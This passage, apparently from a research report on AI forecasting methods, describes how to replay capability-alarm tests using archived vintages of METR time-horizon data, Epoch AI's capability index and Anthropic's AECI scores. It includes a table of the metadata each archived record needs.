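METR's time horizons are among the easiest AI data to replay. METR's time-horizon page has charts of both versions, the analysis code and the raw data. METR hosts its code on GitHub, which normally keeps earlier copies of each file, so an analyst may be able to recover vintages between the two named versions. The date a file was saved there can differ from the date METR announced the result, so the analyst should check it against METR's update log.

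Epoch AI's download files are harder to use because Epoch overwrites them, as often as daily. The tables published with its analyses preserve some vintages of the capability index. For the model database, third parties have saved a few copies, such as DataHub's from March 2026. Comparing these copies shows that a value changed between two dates but rarely why. With so few copies, a test can also miss an alarm that started and stopped between them.

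Combining vintages creates another problem. For its 2026 test of whether AI capabilities had accelerated, Epoch AI added a GPT-3.5 score from an earlier trend analysis to its current index to extend the data back to March 2022. This was practical, but someone repeating the test needs to know that one score came from a different fit.

Anthropic's system cards provide dated vintages of AECI, and some include a list of corrections. For example, a day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic revised the naming in the AECI section to distinguish its index from Epoch's. This changed the wording, so it should not count as a data revision. The scores are harder to obtain. For the Opus 4.8 prediction, the analyst had Claude read them off a chart, which can introduce small errors that look like revisions.

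A usable archive would keep every published value and add a new record when a value changes. The table lists what each record needs, with a case from METR, Epoch or Anthropic that shows why.

| Information | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Release date and first publication date | GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, but METR added it in February 2026 |
| Exact model version | METR tested an early Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's AECI score was for the April 7 version |
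| Tests and code used | Anthropic scored Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations instead of 25 |
| Measurement or lower limit | METR described Mythos Preview's horizon as at least 16 hours, but its data file contains 17.4 |
| Group and the rule for membership | Epoch changed its criteria for notable and frontier models |
| Reason for each change | METR's update log omits its largest revision, Time Horizon 1.1 |

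Outsiders cannot use public archives to test an alarm that relies on internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers, so outsiders cannot replay METR's full assessment. Evaluators with access could still fix a rule in advance, run it on each internal vintage and publish the dates on which it raised or withdrew an alarm, noting whether new models or revised scores caused each change. Outsiders could then check the rule's timing without seeing the confidential scores.
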